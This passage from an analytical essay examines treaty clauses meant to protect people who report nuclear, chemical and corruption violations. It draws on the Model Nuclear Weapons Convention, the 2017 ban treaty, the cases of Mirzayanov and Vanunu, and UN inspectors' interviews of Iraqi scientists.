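Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq to test the objection that citizens of a dictatorship would not dare to report violations. He supposed that most countries had already joined the treaty. If Iraq refused to join, other states would take this as a sign that it intended to build nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier.

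The first half of this argument is reasonable, though it depends on how firmly other governments would act. The second half is less convincing, because the secret police could watch the door of a monitoring office. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in countries without democracy. But he thought these countries would still have many scientists with a social conscience who were ready to report, particularly if the law required it.

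#### Hoaxes

False reports could overwhelm the system or cause an international crisis, and Rotblat recognised that a government planning a violation might send them deliberately to discredit the system. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking whether people who gave their names were acting in good faith, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. He also worried that rewards would encourage false reports, and thought people should generally act from moral obligation.

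Ignoring every anonymous report seems too strict. The people in the most danger have the best reasons to hide their names, and inspectors can sometimes check a tip without knowing who sent it. If a caller gives the location of an undeclared laboratory, for example, inspectors can ask to visit it. It would make more sense to require a name only when the report depends on the person's word.

#### Disloyalty

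Many well-meaning people would find it distasteful to report their colleagues or their country. Rotblat argued that people already extend their loyalty from family to profession to nation, and that nuclear weapons made it necessary to extend it again, to mankind. He expected the stigma to disappear once international and national law approved of reporting. He told those who saw this as a loss of sovereignty that every treaty involves some, and noted that the British parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own. Britain has since left the European Union, so a country can also withdraw such a concession.

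Rotblat listed people whom governments had punished as dissidents, traitors or spies: the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, the Israeli nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed. The Rosenbergs do not fit his argument, because American courts convicted them of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, a rival power, and a duty to inform an international authority would not have protected them. A clause of the kind Rotblat wanted must clearly distinguish reporting to an international authority from passing secrets to a rival power, or governments will have an easy reason to reject it.

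### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

The model treaty of 1997 put many of these ideas into legal language. Its drafters revised it in April 2007, and the revised text appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica* (2008), which Costa Rica and Malaysia asked the Secretary-General to circulate. The two governments presented the model treaty as a tool for negotiations and did not expect states to adopt it word for word. As in the draft protocol on biological weapons, square brackets mark unsettled wording, and several of the bracketed passages concern people who report violations.

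Article VI requires each party to extend its criminal law to cover the convention's crimes and to provide "all necessary protection" for people who report violations. The details are in Articles I and VII.

#### The crimes

Section B of Article I makes individuals and companies criminally responsible for most of what the convention forbids states to do, "regardless of their position, residence, citizenship or country of incorporation". They may not use, threaten to use, develop, test, produce, keep or transfer nuclear weapons, or attempt to do so. Similar bans cover delivery vehicles, weapon components and the most dangerous nuclear materials. Assisting anyone "in any way" in a prohibited activity is also a crime.

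These offences are very broad. The definition of a threat includes maintaining an earlier policy that creates the impression that a nuclear weapon may be used, so a defence minister who restated her country's deterrence policy could be committing a crime. Funding nuclear weapons research is an offence, except for research on disarmament. The drafters had not settled whether doing the research should also be an offence, so they put the words "or conduct" in brackets. Unlike the Harvard Sussex draft, the model treaty does not require that people act knowingly, and it has no defence of reasonable belief. National legislators could add these safeguards, without which a machinist could be convicted for making parts he did not know were for a nuclear weapon.

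Weiss asks when the crimes begin. The convention would give states up to 15 years to destroy their weapons, and Russia and the United States could still have 1,000 warheads each after five years. He asks why states should be allowed to keep the weapons for so long if using or threatening to use them is a crime from the first day. The convention exempts activities consistent with carrying it out, which probably protects a soldier who guards a warhead awaiting destruction. But even an implied threat to use the warheads would be a crime, and the convention gives no other purpose for them in the meantime.

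#### Trial at home, abroad or in The Hague

Under section A of Article VII, a state must try any citizen or resident accused of a crime under the convention if it finds the person on its territory. Another party that finds the suspect may try them or extradite them to the state with jurisdiction over the alleged crime. If the states concerned are unable or unwilling to conduct adequate proceedings, they must surrender the suspect to the International Criminal Court, provided the court has jurisdiction.

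Weiss sees a gap in that proviso. He asks whether the suspect goes "scot-free" if the court refuses the case or has no jurisdiction. The gap is large because the court's statute does not make it a crime to build or keep a nuclear weapon. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian report that Mexico proposed in 2009 to add the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons to the statute's list of war crimes. Even that change would not cover a scientist who designed one.

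Weiss would fill the gap with a broader form of universal jurisdiction. If neither the state where the crime took place nor the state where the suspect is found held a trial, any other party could, as long as the second state was willing to extradite the suspect. This would help if a weapons designer fled to a country that did not want to try her, but not if she stayed at home and worked for her government, which would have to agree to hand her over.

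#### The duty to report

Section B of Article VII of the convention requires all "persons", a term that includes companies, to report any violation to a new Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. This responsibility "takes precedence over any obligation not to disclose information" under national security laws or employment contracts. A physicist at a secret laboratory who was charged with revealing state secrets could therefore cite the convention in her defense, if her country's courts applied it or her parliament had changed the secrecy law.

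The model's list of offences leaves out failure to report, which is a crime under Bohn's plan, so the model's duty to report works mainly as a defence for people who choose to speak. This is probably the better design. A penalty for silence would apply to thousands of junior employees who had suspected something, and it could make them even less willing to admit later what they had known.

The convention keeps a milder version of Bohn's demand for publicity. States must spread information about the convention's requirements and include it in the training of relevant personnel.

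Another paragraph would require the Agency to keep reports confidential until someone files formal charges, except where an investigation makes disclosure necessary. The whole paragraph is in brackets, and if negotiators dropped it, the physicist would have to report but the Agency would have no duty under it to keep her name confidential. Even if they kept it, that duty would end once charges were filed, when the accused and their employer would have the strongest reasons to look for her.

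#### Protection at home

Section C begins with general guarantees. Anyone who reports a suspected violation keeps full civil and political rights, and states must ensure that no one loses rights or "privileges" for reporting it. The word "privileges" could matter a good deal in a weapons laboratory, because a lawyer could argue that it covers security clearances. A government can end someone's career there by withdrawing their clearance, without dismissing them.

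The immunity clause is stronger. A person who gives the Agency or her country's authority information about a known or suspected violation "cannot be arrested, prosecuted or tried on account thereof". The words "in good faith" appear in brackets. Omitting them would give immunity to someone who invented a violation to harm a rival, but if they are included, a prosecutor could bring the person who reported to trial by claiming that she acted from resentment. A narrower condition, such as that she must not have known the information was false, would deny immunity to liars and leave less room for arguments about her motives.

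The immunity covers only reports to those two bodies. If she went to a newspaper because the national authority had ignored her, this clause would not protect her from prosecution.

The convention bars employers from discriminating against employees or job applicants for opposing a suspected violation, reporting it, or helping with an investigation. Covering applicants is sensible because nuclear physics is a small field, and laboratories could otherwise refuse to hire anyone known to have reported an earlier employer. The convention does not set a penalty for the employer or a remedy for the employee, so whether a dismissed employee got her job back would depend on national law.

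If a national authority or court rules against the physicist because of what she told the Agency, she may appeal to the Agency, whose decision is final. The drafters left the time limit blank. Many governments would find it hard to accept that an international body could overrule their courts, and the drafters did not provide a court to hear these appeals. The Agency's three main organs are a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. If the council heard the appeal, its members might include the government that had imprisoned her.

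Weiss questions whether a new agency is a good idea. He suggests expanding the charter of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. That might save money and time, but it would not settle who should hear individual appeals.

#### Asylum

Under the next paragraph, the Agency and every party must protect anyone who reports a violation to the Agency. For individuals, this protection includes "the right of asylum in all other States Parties" if their safety or security is in danger where they live, even temporarily. At least one draft treaty on artificial intelligence also contains an asylum clause.

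The clause gives the physicist many countries to choose from for refuge. Weiss explains that the convention would take effect only after all nuclear weapon states, all other states with nuclear weapons programmes and at least 40 more countries with reactors or nuclear programmes had ratified it. A Russian could therefore go to the United States, and an American to China. This requirement would also let a single nuclear-armed government delay the protections for everyone by not ratifying, although another article allows states to waive the requirement.

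She can use the right only after leaving her country, and the clause does not oblige her government to let her leave. It does not mention her family, whom Clark and Sohn had included, so a government could threaten her relatives to keep her quiet. It also does not specify who decides whether she is in danger. The earlier paragraphs protect people who report a "suspected" violation, but this one refers only to "a violation". That may be an oversight, but a country that did not want to offend her government could use the wording to refuse her asylum until someone had proved her right.

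#### Payments and leniency

A bracketed paragraph would allow, but not require, the Agency's executive council to pay people who provide important information, and it sets no amount. Szilard proposed a guaranteed million dollars, but a smaller and less certain reward may attract fewer of the false reports that worried Rotblat.

The final paragraph contains the exemption for people who confess to a violation. The 2007 text is stricter than Weiss's summary, because the person must confess before the Agency hears of the violation from any other source. The Agency must then consider how serious the violation was and whether its consequences have yet to occur or can still be reversed.

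This gives members of a secret programme a reason to hurry, because only the first to confess can benefit. It also leaves each of them unsure whether a colleague has already confessed. A physicist who helped build a warhead cannot be prosecuted for reporting it, but she might be prosecuted for building it, and she would learn the Agency's decision only after confessing. An exemption with fixed conditions would be a stronger incentive and would partly answer Weiss's worry about the Agency's powers.

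In his essay, Weiss does not object to the reporting duty or the asylum clause. He mainly complains that the convention's slow timetable might never lead to total abolition, and he presents the convention's flaws as a reason to start serious negotiations at once.

### Punishment without protection in the 2017 ban treaty

The treaty that states did negotiate, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), is much shorter. Article 1 forbids states to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article 5, in the wording of the mine treaty, requires each party to back these bans with penal sanctions. Ireland, for example, passed a Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2019 that sets out prohibitions and penalties.

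The treaty does not oblige anyone to report violations, nor does it require states to protect people who do, whether through immunity, a rule against dismissal or a right to asylum. It also does not create an agency like the one in the model convention. Article 4 leaves the parties to designate an international authority to verify the elimination of weapons programmes, but does not task that authority with receiving reports from individuals. A physicist in Ireland who discovered that her employer was supplying a foreign weapons programme could rely on any general whistleblower law Ireland had, but not on the treaty.

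Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian write that a "Rotblat clause" proposed during the negotiations included mechanisms for societal verification and protections for the people involved, but that it "was not agreed". They cite a working paper by Zia Mian and two colleagues, which the conference listed as a contribution from a non-governmental organisation. The paper is dated 22 June 2017, 15 days before the treaty, which left little time to persuade governments to take up a new subject.

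### Proposals since 2017

Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account, but societal verification has since developed in a different direction. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian describe a community of independent analysts who use commercial satellite images and other public sources to look for suspicious nuclear activity. Most are based in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to study countries that already worry the US government and its allies. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian warn that without Rotblat's aim, the practice may spread distrust between countries.

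The new methods also sidestep the problem of protection. An analyst in New Jersey who publishes pictures of a foreign reactor does not usually need asylum, but her pictures cannot show what physicists are calculating inside an office building. An employee there who told her would still take most of the old risks.

Philippe and Mian, in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, propose implementing the Rotblat clause through national law. They argue that a nuclear-armed state that joined the ban treaty would be changing its institutions and its view of its own security, and that verification should let it demonstrate this change. As part of its duties under Article 5, the state should give the public a right to know, require people to report activities of concern, and protect those who do. Former weapons scientists and technicians in particular could then act as what Szilard called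 "the chief guardians of the arrangement".

A practical advantage is that a state can do this without amending the treaty. Article 5 may not require it, since it mentions penal sanctions but not reporting. A government that sincerely wanted to disarm might pass such a law to reassure its neighbours, but one that joined in order to cheat could leave the law out or ignore it once passed. Philippe and Mian can fairly reply that an honest government may have a dishonest successor. If that successor secretly restarted the programme, it would have to repeal the protection in public or prosecute a scientist for reporting the programme as the law still required.

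The ban treaty offers two ways to make the protection harder to remove. Under Article 4, a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons must negotiate a legally binding plan for eliminating its programme, and the other parties must approve the plan. They could insist that it include a Rotblat clause. Article 8 also allows the parties to consider additional protocols on eliminating weapons programmes. A protocol could commit all the states that accepted it to grant asylum, which a disarming state's own legislation cannot do.

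## Mirzayanov, Vanunu and the Iraqi weapons scientists

No state has ever had to honour an arms treaty clause protecting people who report violations, so the best evidence about such clauses comes from weapons specialists who were not covered by one. Russia prosecuted the chemist Vil Mirzayanov over a newspaper article about a nerve agent, then dropped the case after 17 months. Israeli agents abducted the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu, who served 18 years in prison and afterwards could not leave the country. The Security Council empowered inspectors in Iraq to question scientists in private and help them go abroad with their families. The inspectors held few private interviews before the 2003 war and apparently took nobody out of the country.

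### Vil Mirzayanov

Mirzayanov headed the counterintelligence department at Russia's leading military institute for chemical research. He lost his job in February 1992 after speaking out against a secret weapons programme, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). That September he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had kept developing a new binary nerve agent, which forms when two components mix, while assuring other countries that it had stopped producing such weapons. The agent belonged to the Novichok family.

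The article did not report a treaty violation in the strict sense. According to the Iofe Foundation's *Mirzayanov Vil Sultanovich*, a biography in a Russian historical archive, Mirzayanov accused the authorities of violating the "Paris Convention" on chemical weapons. But states only began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention, in Paris, in January 1993, four months after the article appeared. Russia signed that month, before it put him on trial, but the convention did not enter into force until 1997.

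Russian officials relied on this gap. A reporter who covered the case recalls in The New Zealand Herald that the government said it had never given up defensive research and was not stockpiling Novichok. "We played the game under the agreed-upon rules", General Anatoly Kuntsevich, President Boris Yeltsin's adviser on chemical disarmament, told him. This was a plausible legal argument in 1992, but it did not address the charge of bad faith, because Yeltsin had publicly committed Russia that January to halting production.

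#### The charge and the secret rules

Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992. They also searched Fyodorov's flat and held him for a day. Prosecutors charged Mirzayanov under Article 75 of the criminal code, which punished the disclosure of state secrets with two to five years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Unwelcome Return of State Secrets*. He left Lefortovo prison on 3 November after reformers in parliament intervened, but remained under house arrest.

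Article 75 was public, but the rules that prosecutors used to apply it were secret. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes a secret decree that Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed in March 1993 to make the disclosures a crime retroactively. The institute's deputy director had written to the Security Ministry in 1992 about bringing criminal charges, and the institute's representative later told a court that the deputy director had followed an instruction that was still secret. Mirzayanov replied that no such instruction existed, according to The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov*. The authorities would not tell him the details of the charge, because those were also a state secret.

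The prosecution made Russia's position harder to defend. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that unless Russia dropped the case, others would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth. A weapon that does not exist cannot be a state secret, so a conviction would have confirmed much of what he wrote.

#### How the case ended

The trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, days before President Bill Clinton was due in Moscow. The US State Department had asked several times for international observers to attend, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. Mirzayanov then refused to take part, calling the trial a Stalinist farce and a crime against Russia's new constitution, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The constitution, which dated from December 1993, forbids courts to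 apply unpublished rules that affect people's rights or to punish acts that were not offences when committed. Mirzayanov spent about a month in a maximum-security prison for refusing to take part.

On 11 March 1994 the acting prosecutor general closed the case on the ground that Mirzayanov's actions did not amount to a crime. That explanation is consistent with the strong constitutional objection, but politics probably affected the timing. The United States had protested against the prosecution, and a week earlier the Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, had said Yeltsin was eager to see it end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994). The disclosures also mattered to American senators, who had yet to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of them asked the government to keep pursuing the questions Mirzayanov had raised, according to the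 Congressional Record (1994).

Mirzayanov, who had spent about 40 days in prison, sued the prosecutors, his institute and the counterintelligence service, and won 30 million roubles. A court later overturned the award, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. His claim against the counterintelligence service had failed because a court held that it was not responsible for the actions of its predecessor, the Security Ministry. When he later emigrated to the United States, he no longer faced a trial, so he did not need another country to protect him from one.

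#### What a protection clause could have done

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention covers only nuclear weapons, but a chemical treaty could copy its clauses. The immunity clause would have forbidden Russia to arrest or try Mirzayanov for giving information to the treaty's agency or to a national authority, but it would not have covered an article in *Moscow News*. He also could not have reported to the chemical treaty's agency, the OPCW, in 1992, because it did not yet exist.

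The model's rule against discrimination at work fits Mirzayanov's situation better, because it also protects employees who oppose a suspected violation, and he lost his job eight months before his arrest. But the model sets no penalty or remedy, and a secret institute could easily have given another reason for dismissing him. A promise to keep his name confidential would have helped him even less, because he had already objected openly and the Security Ministry would have suspected him first.

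Russia could have evaded the immunity clause most easily with a secret decree like Chernomyrdin's. An international agency cannot object to a rule it has never seen, and a defendant who sent the agency a copy might be committing a second offence. Drafters could borrow from the Russian constitution and forbid states to apply unpublished law to anyone who reports a violation.

Publicity seems to have helped Mirzayanov at least as much as any legal rule. Scientists and governments abroad could protest because they had read about him. If a treaty protects only reports to an agency, a chemist who follows the procedure may have no outside supporters when her government breaks its promise to protect her. The treaty should therefore also protect people who go to the press after the agency or the national authority has failed to act.

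### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear research centre at Dimona, described his work to the *Sunday Times* of London and gave the newspaper photographs. According to Amnesty International (2016), agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, abducted him in Italy on 30 September 1986 and took him secretly to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. Amnesty International reports that he spent the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement.

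Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The work at Dimona therefore broke no promise under that treaty, and Vanunu had no breach of it to report. His defence rested on conscience. The nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby thought Vanunu believed that the Israeli and international public had a right to know about the programme. A duty to report treaty violations would not have helped him, because it would apply only to promises his government had made.

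By abducting Vanunu, Israel also avoided an extradition hearing. A foreign judge might well have refused to send him back, since many countries do not extradite people for political offences, and treason is the classic example. He had given his information to a newspaper rather than an enemy government, but Israeli law still let the court punish him as a spy.

#### Restrictions after his release

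Vanunu completed his sentence on 21 April 2004. Israeli officials considered holding him without trial, but the attorney general rejected that as illegal, according to Amnesty International (2010). Reuters reported in Dawn that officials softened the planned restrictions because justice officials thought the Supreme Court might strike them down. The interior minister, Avraham Poraz, then barred Vanunu from leaving the country for a year. Human Rights Watch (2004) objected that the restrictions breached basic principles of due process.

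The authorities kept renewing the ban. A military order, renewed every six months, also forbade Vanunu to communicate with foreigners or visit foreign embassies. In December 2009 a court convicted him of breaking these terms by meeting foreigners, including his Norwegian girlfriend, and sentenced him to community service. He did not perform it, saying he feared assault. He went back to jail in May 2010, according to Index on Censorship's *Mordechai Vanunu jailed again in Israel* (2010). The authorities later refused to let him address the British Parliament, although 54 of its members had invited him, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu*.

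Vanunu repeatedly asked Israel's High Court to lift the restrictions. JTA reports that one of the court's refusals allowed the seventh extension since his release. The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel* reports that, in another ruling, the judges accepted that he still had secret information that would endanger the state if he revealed it. Bob reports in *High Court* that the judges thought the government had met its standard of proof but should review the restrictions regularly and rigorously. The judges relied on material the state had shown them, so outsiders cannot assess how dangerous a technician's knowledge from the 1980s still was. Vanunu dismissed the contents of a scrapbook as basic information with no importance for Israel's security.

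He had hoped to move to the United States to live with a family that had adopted him. He also asked Norway for asylum in 2004, but the government refused because he had applied from outside the country. The travel ban prevented him from going there to apply again, and he could not lawfully enter an embassy in Israel to ask for help.

#### What the model convention would have changed

The model convention's asylum clause might have changed Norway's decision, because it gives people who report violations to the treaty's agency a right to asylum in every other state party, even if they are not already there. But it does not oblige a government to let anyone leave, so it would not have changed Israel's decision. An asylum clause needs a matching duty to issue a passport and permit departure. A government could still break that duty, but it could no longer claim that the treaty allowed it to keep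 the person at home.

The clause might have been more useful in September 1986, when Vanunu was already abroad. Even without it, Italy could object that foreign agents had seized someone on its territory. If he had told the agency as well as the newspaper, Italy would also have owed him protection under the treaty, and arguably could not have dropped the matter to preserve good relations with Israel.

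Israel could have argued that its later restrictions on Vanunu were compatible even with the model's guarantee that people who report violations keep their civil and political rights. It presented the restrictions as a way to stop him revealing something else, not as further punishment for talking to the *Sunday Times*. A government could make the same argument about nearly any insider, since few people tell everything they know in their first report. To rule out this argument, the treaty would have to protect later reports on the same programme and limit how long a state can restrict someone because of what they might still disclose.

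All of this assumes that Israel had joined the treaty. If it had not joined, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other countries could still have offered Vanunu asylum, but Israel would have had no treaty duty to leave him alone.

### Private interviews in Iraq

The inspectors in Iraq had a stronger legal position than any treaty is likely to provide. Security Council Resolution 1441 of 8 November 2002 gave Iraq a final chance to prove that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Under paragraph 5, inspectors could interview anyone they wished, in or outside Iraq, and decide whether an Iraqi official could be present. They could also help interviewees and their families travel abroad.

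Two bodies had these powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work, and the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for the other weapons. Testimony was important to UNMOVIC because Iraq said it had destroyed many weapons in 1991 but had few documents to prove it.

#### How many scientists agreed

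At first, every scientist UNMOVIC approached refused to be interviewed alone by its inspectors. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that Iraq promised on 20 January 2003 to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Three who had refused agreed just before Blix returned to Baghdad in early February. The table combines that report with an IAEA press statement (2003), Blix's briefing to the Security Council on 7 March, and the final total in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

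| Date in 2003 | Requested by UNMOVIC | Private interviews on its terms |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 13 people | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 people | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 people | 10 |
| 18 March (withdrawal) | 54 interviews | 14 |

UNMOVIC therefore held about a quarter of the interviews it requested, most of them in its last three weeks in Iraq. The American and British forces gathering near Iraq's borders may explain the late improvement better than paragraph 5, whose wording had not changed since November.

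The main dispute was over witnesses and tape recorders. In late January one man came to the hotel where UNMOVIC had arranged to meet him, but he brought an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. UNMOVIC did not hold the interview. In March it declined to interview a chemical researcher who wanted to record the conversation. According to the IAEA, this was the fifth interview in about two weeks to fail over such a condition.

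The IAEA was more flexible. Its inspectors interviewed all 17 people they chose, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). The first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later ones came alone but taped the conversation, and only two agreed to speak in private without a recording. The IAEA told the Security Council that the interviewees kept their tapes. Even so, it found most of the 17 interviews a significant help in understanding Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Taped interviews can evidently help with technical questions, but they are a poor way to ask someone to expose their government.

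#### Why the scientists hesitated

A scientist who spoke to inspectors alone could not later prove what she had told them. If inspectors then raided a hidden store, the security services might blame her. A tape of the interview would let her show that she had revealed nothing, which is probably why so many people asked for one. Confidentiality could not solve this problem, because UNMOVIC summoned people through the Iraqi government, so the government knew whom to suspect.

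Iraqis also knew what could happen to someone who defected. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, fled to Jordan in 1995 and talked to inspectors there. He returned to Iraq the following year, and members of his clan killed him within days. Paragraph 5 allowed inspectors to help family members travel, but a scientist's parents, cousins and colleagues would mostly have stayed behind.

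Many scientists may have had nothing to reveal. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, and American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. A truthful scientist could only have repeated the government's position that the weapons no longer existed. Blix doubted such testimony, and told the Security Council in June 2003 that the regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). A scientist could therefore take a serious risk to meet the inspectors and still not persuade them.

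#### Why nobody went abroad

Interviews abroad might have made such testimony more believable. Blix told the Council on 7 March that it was difficult to rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq, and that he intended to request interviews abroad "shortly". Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* had reported a plan to hold them in Cyprus. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, before carrying out the plan. The IAEA had not held any interviews abroad under paragraph 5 either, although it questioned three Iraqis who already lived in exile.

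Time was short, but the inspectors had also been reluctant. Some American officials wanted them to remove weapons experts by force if the experts refused to leave. Blix answered that his team would not abduct anyone and was not "serving as a defection agency", according to The Scientist's *Spiriting away scientists*. He had good reason to refuse, because forcing a scientist onto an aircraft would have violated her rights, endangered any relatives left behind, and supported Iraq's earlier complaint that inspectors were serving foreign intelligence agencies.

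The resolution also did not specify where interviewees would go, how they and their families would get there, or which country would let them stay. The IAEA had settled some of these points before it withdrew, including where the interviews would take place and what guarantees of asylum people would need, but it reported no offers from particular countries.

Asylum can also attract false testimony. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. UNMOVIC's inspectors looked for the vehicles and found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment. The main source of the claim, an Iraqi who had sought asylum in Germany, admitted in 2011 that he had invented it. An agency that offers asylum needs to check testimony before acting on it, but it has to protect anyone in danger while it checks.

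#### The American visa bill

In late 2002 the US Senate approved a bill, sponsored by Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter, to offer a safe haven to as many as 500 Iraqi weapons scientists and their families. The Senate passed it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*, but the bill did not become law.

The Senate unanimously passed a new version, the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress), on 20 March 2003. By then the war had begun and the inspectors who might have helped scientists leave were gone. The bill would have let the attorney general, working with the secretary of state and the director of the CIA, give permanent residence to scientists who shared information with the US government (Agres, 2003, *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*). It went to the House, where the last action LegiList records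 is its referral to an immigration subcommittee on 5 May.

Unlike the asylum clause in the model convention, the bill gave no one a right to enter. American officials would have chosen whom to admit, and a scientist who had talked only to UN inspectors might not have qualified. The bill's greatest weakness as a way to protect informants was that it rewarded them for helping a government that was preparing to invade their country, which an Iraqi prosecutor could easily have called treason.

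#### What the model's clauses would have added

Unlike the model convention, Resolution 1441 included help with travel and a provision for relatives, but it did not guarantee scientists a place to go. The model's asylum clause would have done so by obliging other countries to accept scientists in danger. With that guarantee, a few of those who refused to meet UNMOVIC in Baghdad might have agreed to an interview in Cyprus.

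Saddam Hussein's government could have ignored almost everything else. Immunity from arrest and a rule against dismissal both depend on police and courts, which a dictator controls. Iraq could also have passed the required criminal law without much effect on state programmes. On 14 February 2003, after repeated requests from the inspectors, it issued a decree against making or importing the banned weapons. The decree applied to people and companies in the private and "mixed" sectors, but UNMOVIC's summary does not mention the ministries and state institutes that had run Iraq's earlier programmes. UNMOVIC asked for clarification, and Iraq promised further legislation, but the war began before Iraq had passed any.

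UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a later review of the inspections, notes that the commission's powers resulted from a war and were unlikely to be a model for future inspections. It adds that even with military pressure behind them, inspectors still depended on the host country to cooperate. A treaty agency would usually have neither those powers nor that military backing. It would do better to let people contact it directly and secretly, and to promise help to those who had already escaped, than to rely on a government to send its scientists for interviews.

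## Treaties in force that protect people who report

Outside arms control, governments have accepted duties to protect people who report wrongdoing. The UN Convention against Corruption of 2003 requires states to consider protecting them. The UN Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture of 2002, which set up inspections of prisons, forbids any sanction against people for giving the inspectors information. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a mainly European treaty on environmental information and decisions, forbids states to penalise people for using the rights it gives them. None of the three guarantees asylum, so anyone who has to flee depends on general refugee law.

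The table compares these clauses with some related ones.

| Clause | Operative words | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Corruption, Article 33 | "shall consider incorporating" protective measures | Anyone who reports to the authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds |
| Convention against Corruption, Article 32 | "shall take appropriate measures", within the state's means | Witnesses and experts who testify |
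| European Civil Law Convention on Corruption (1999), Article 9 | "shall provide in its internal law for appropriate protection" | Employees who report suspected corruption in good faith |
| Convention against Torture (1984), Article 13 | "Steps shall be taken to ensure" protection | People who complain of torture, and witnesses |
| Optional Protocol, Articles 15 and 21 | No official "shall order, apply, permit or tolerate any sanction" | Anyone who informs the inspecting bodies |
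| Aarhus Convention, Article 3(8) | "shall not be penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way" | People exercising their rights under the convention |

### The corruption convention

Article 33 only requires a government to "consider" a whistleblower law, so it could debate a bill, reject it and still comply. If it does pass a law, the article's wording allows that law to exclude, for example, an accountant who reports false invoices to a newspaper instead of the authorities.

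Article 32 is firmer because it requires states to protect witnesses from retaliation, for example by moving them to a new home or concealing their identity. States must also consider agreements with other countries to relocate witnesses abroad. But the accountant gets this protection only if she testifies. Her employer can dismiss her on the day she reports the invoices, and many reports never lead to a trial. If she helped to falsify the invoices, Article 37 requires her government only to consider a lighter sentence or immunity in return for her cooperation.

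The negotiators could have copied stronger wording from earlier treaties. *Whistle-blower protection* (2026), a presentation by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), lists two that protect employees: the European convention in the table and the Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, under which a complaint against an employer for breaking the law is not a valid reason for dismissal.

States parties review one another's laws with UNODC's help. *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, reports that UNODC found 70 per cent of countries lacked protections strong enough to satisfy Article 33. UNODC's figure covers the states reviewed in the first cycle and dates from when the convention had 184 parties, so it is several years old. UNODC's *Whistle-blower protection* page reports that a growing number of states have adopted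 or strengthened such laws, so some of those countries have probably legislated since. The page adds that countries still name people's reluctance to report as one of their main difficulties.

In December 2023 the parties to UNCAC adopted resolution 10/8, their first devoted to reporting persons, according to *Advancing anti-corruption through CoSP10 resolutions* (2025), a submission by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of campaign groups. The resolution reaffirms the importance of "all reporting persons" in detecting corruption (UNCAC Conference of the States Parties, 2023), but such resolutions are not considered binding. Before the next conference, in Doha in December 2025, campaigners asked for safe and confidential reporting channels that would include independent media (UNCAC Coalition, *Protection of Journalists, their Sources and Defenders*, 2025).

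The Doha conference adopted eleven resolutions, none specifically about reporting persons. But the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026) notes that one on environmental crime includes commitments on whistleblower reporting. The next phase of reviews begins in 2027 and is supposed to examine "implementation in practice". That could be more informative than the first cycle, since a country may have a good statute and still let employers dismiss people who rely on it.

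### Prison inspections and information "whether true or false"

The torture protocol created the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a body of independent experts who visit prisons, police stations and other places of detention. The protocol also requires each party to have a national inspection body. Article 15 protects people who talk to the Subcommittee, and Article 21 protects those who talk to the national body. Both articles apply to any information, "whether true or false".

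Those four words remove the usual excuse for punishing an informant. If the law protected only true statements, a prison governor could accuse a nurse of lying about a beating and use the proceedings to find out what she had told the inspectors. The protection also lets a prisoner lie without being punished. That seems acceptable in a prison, because the inspectors can examine the cell themselves and can only make recommendations. It would not be acceptable to protect deliberately false reports of hidden warheads in the same way.

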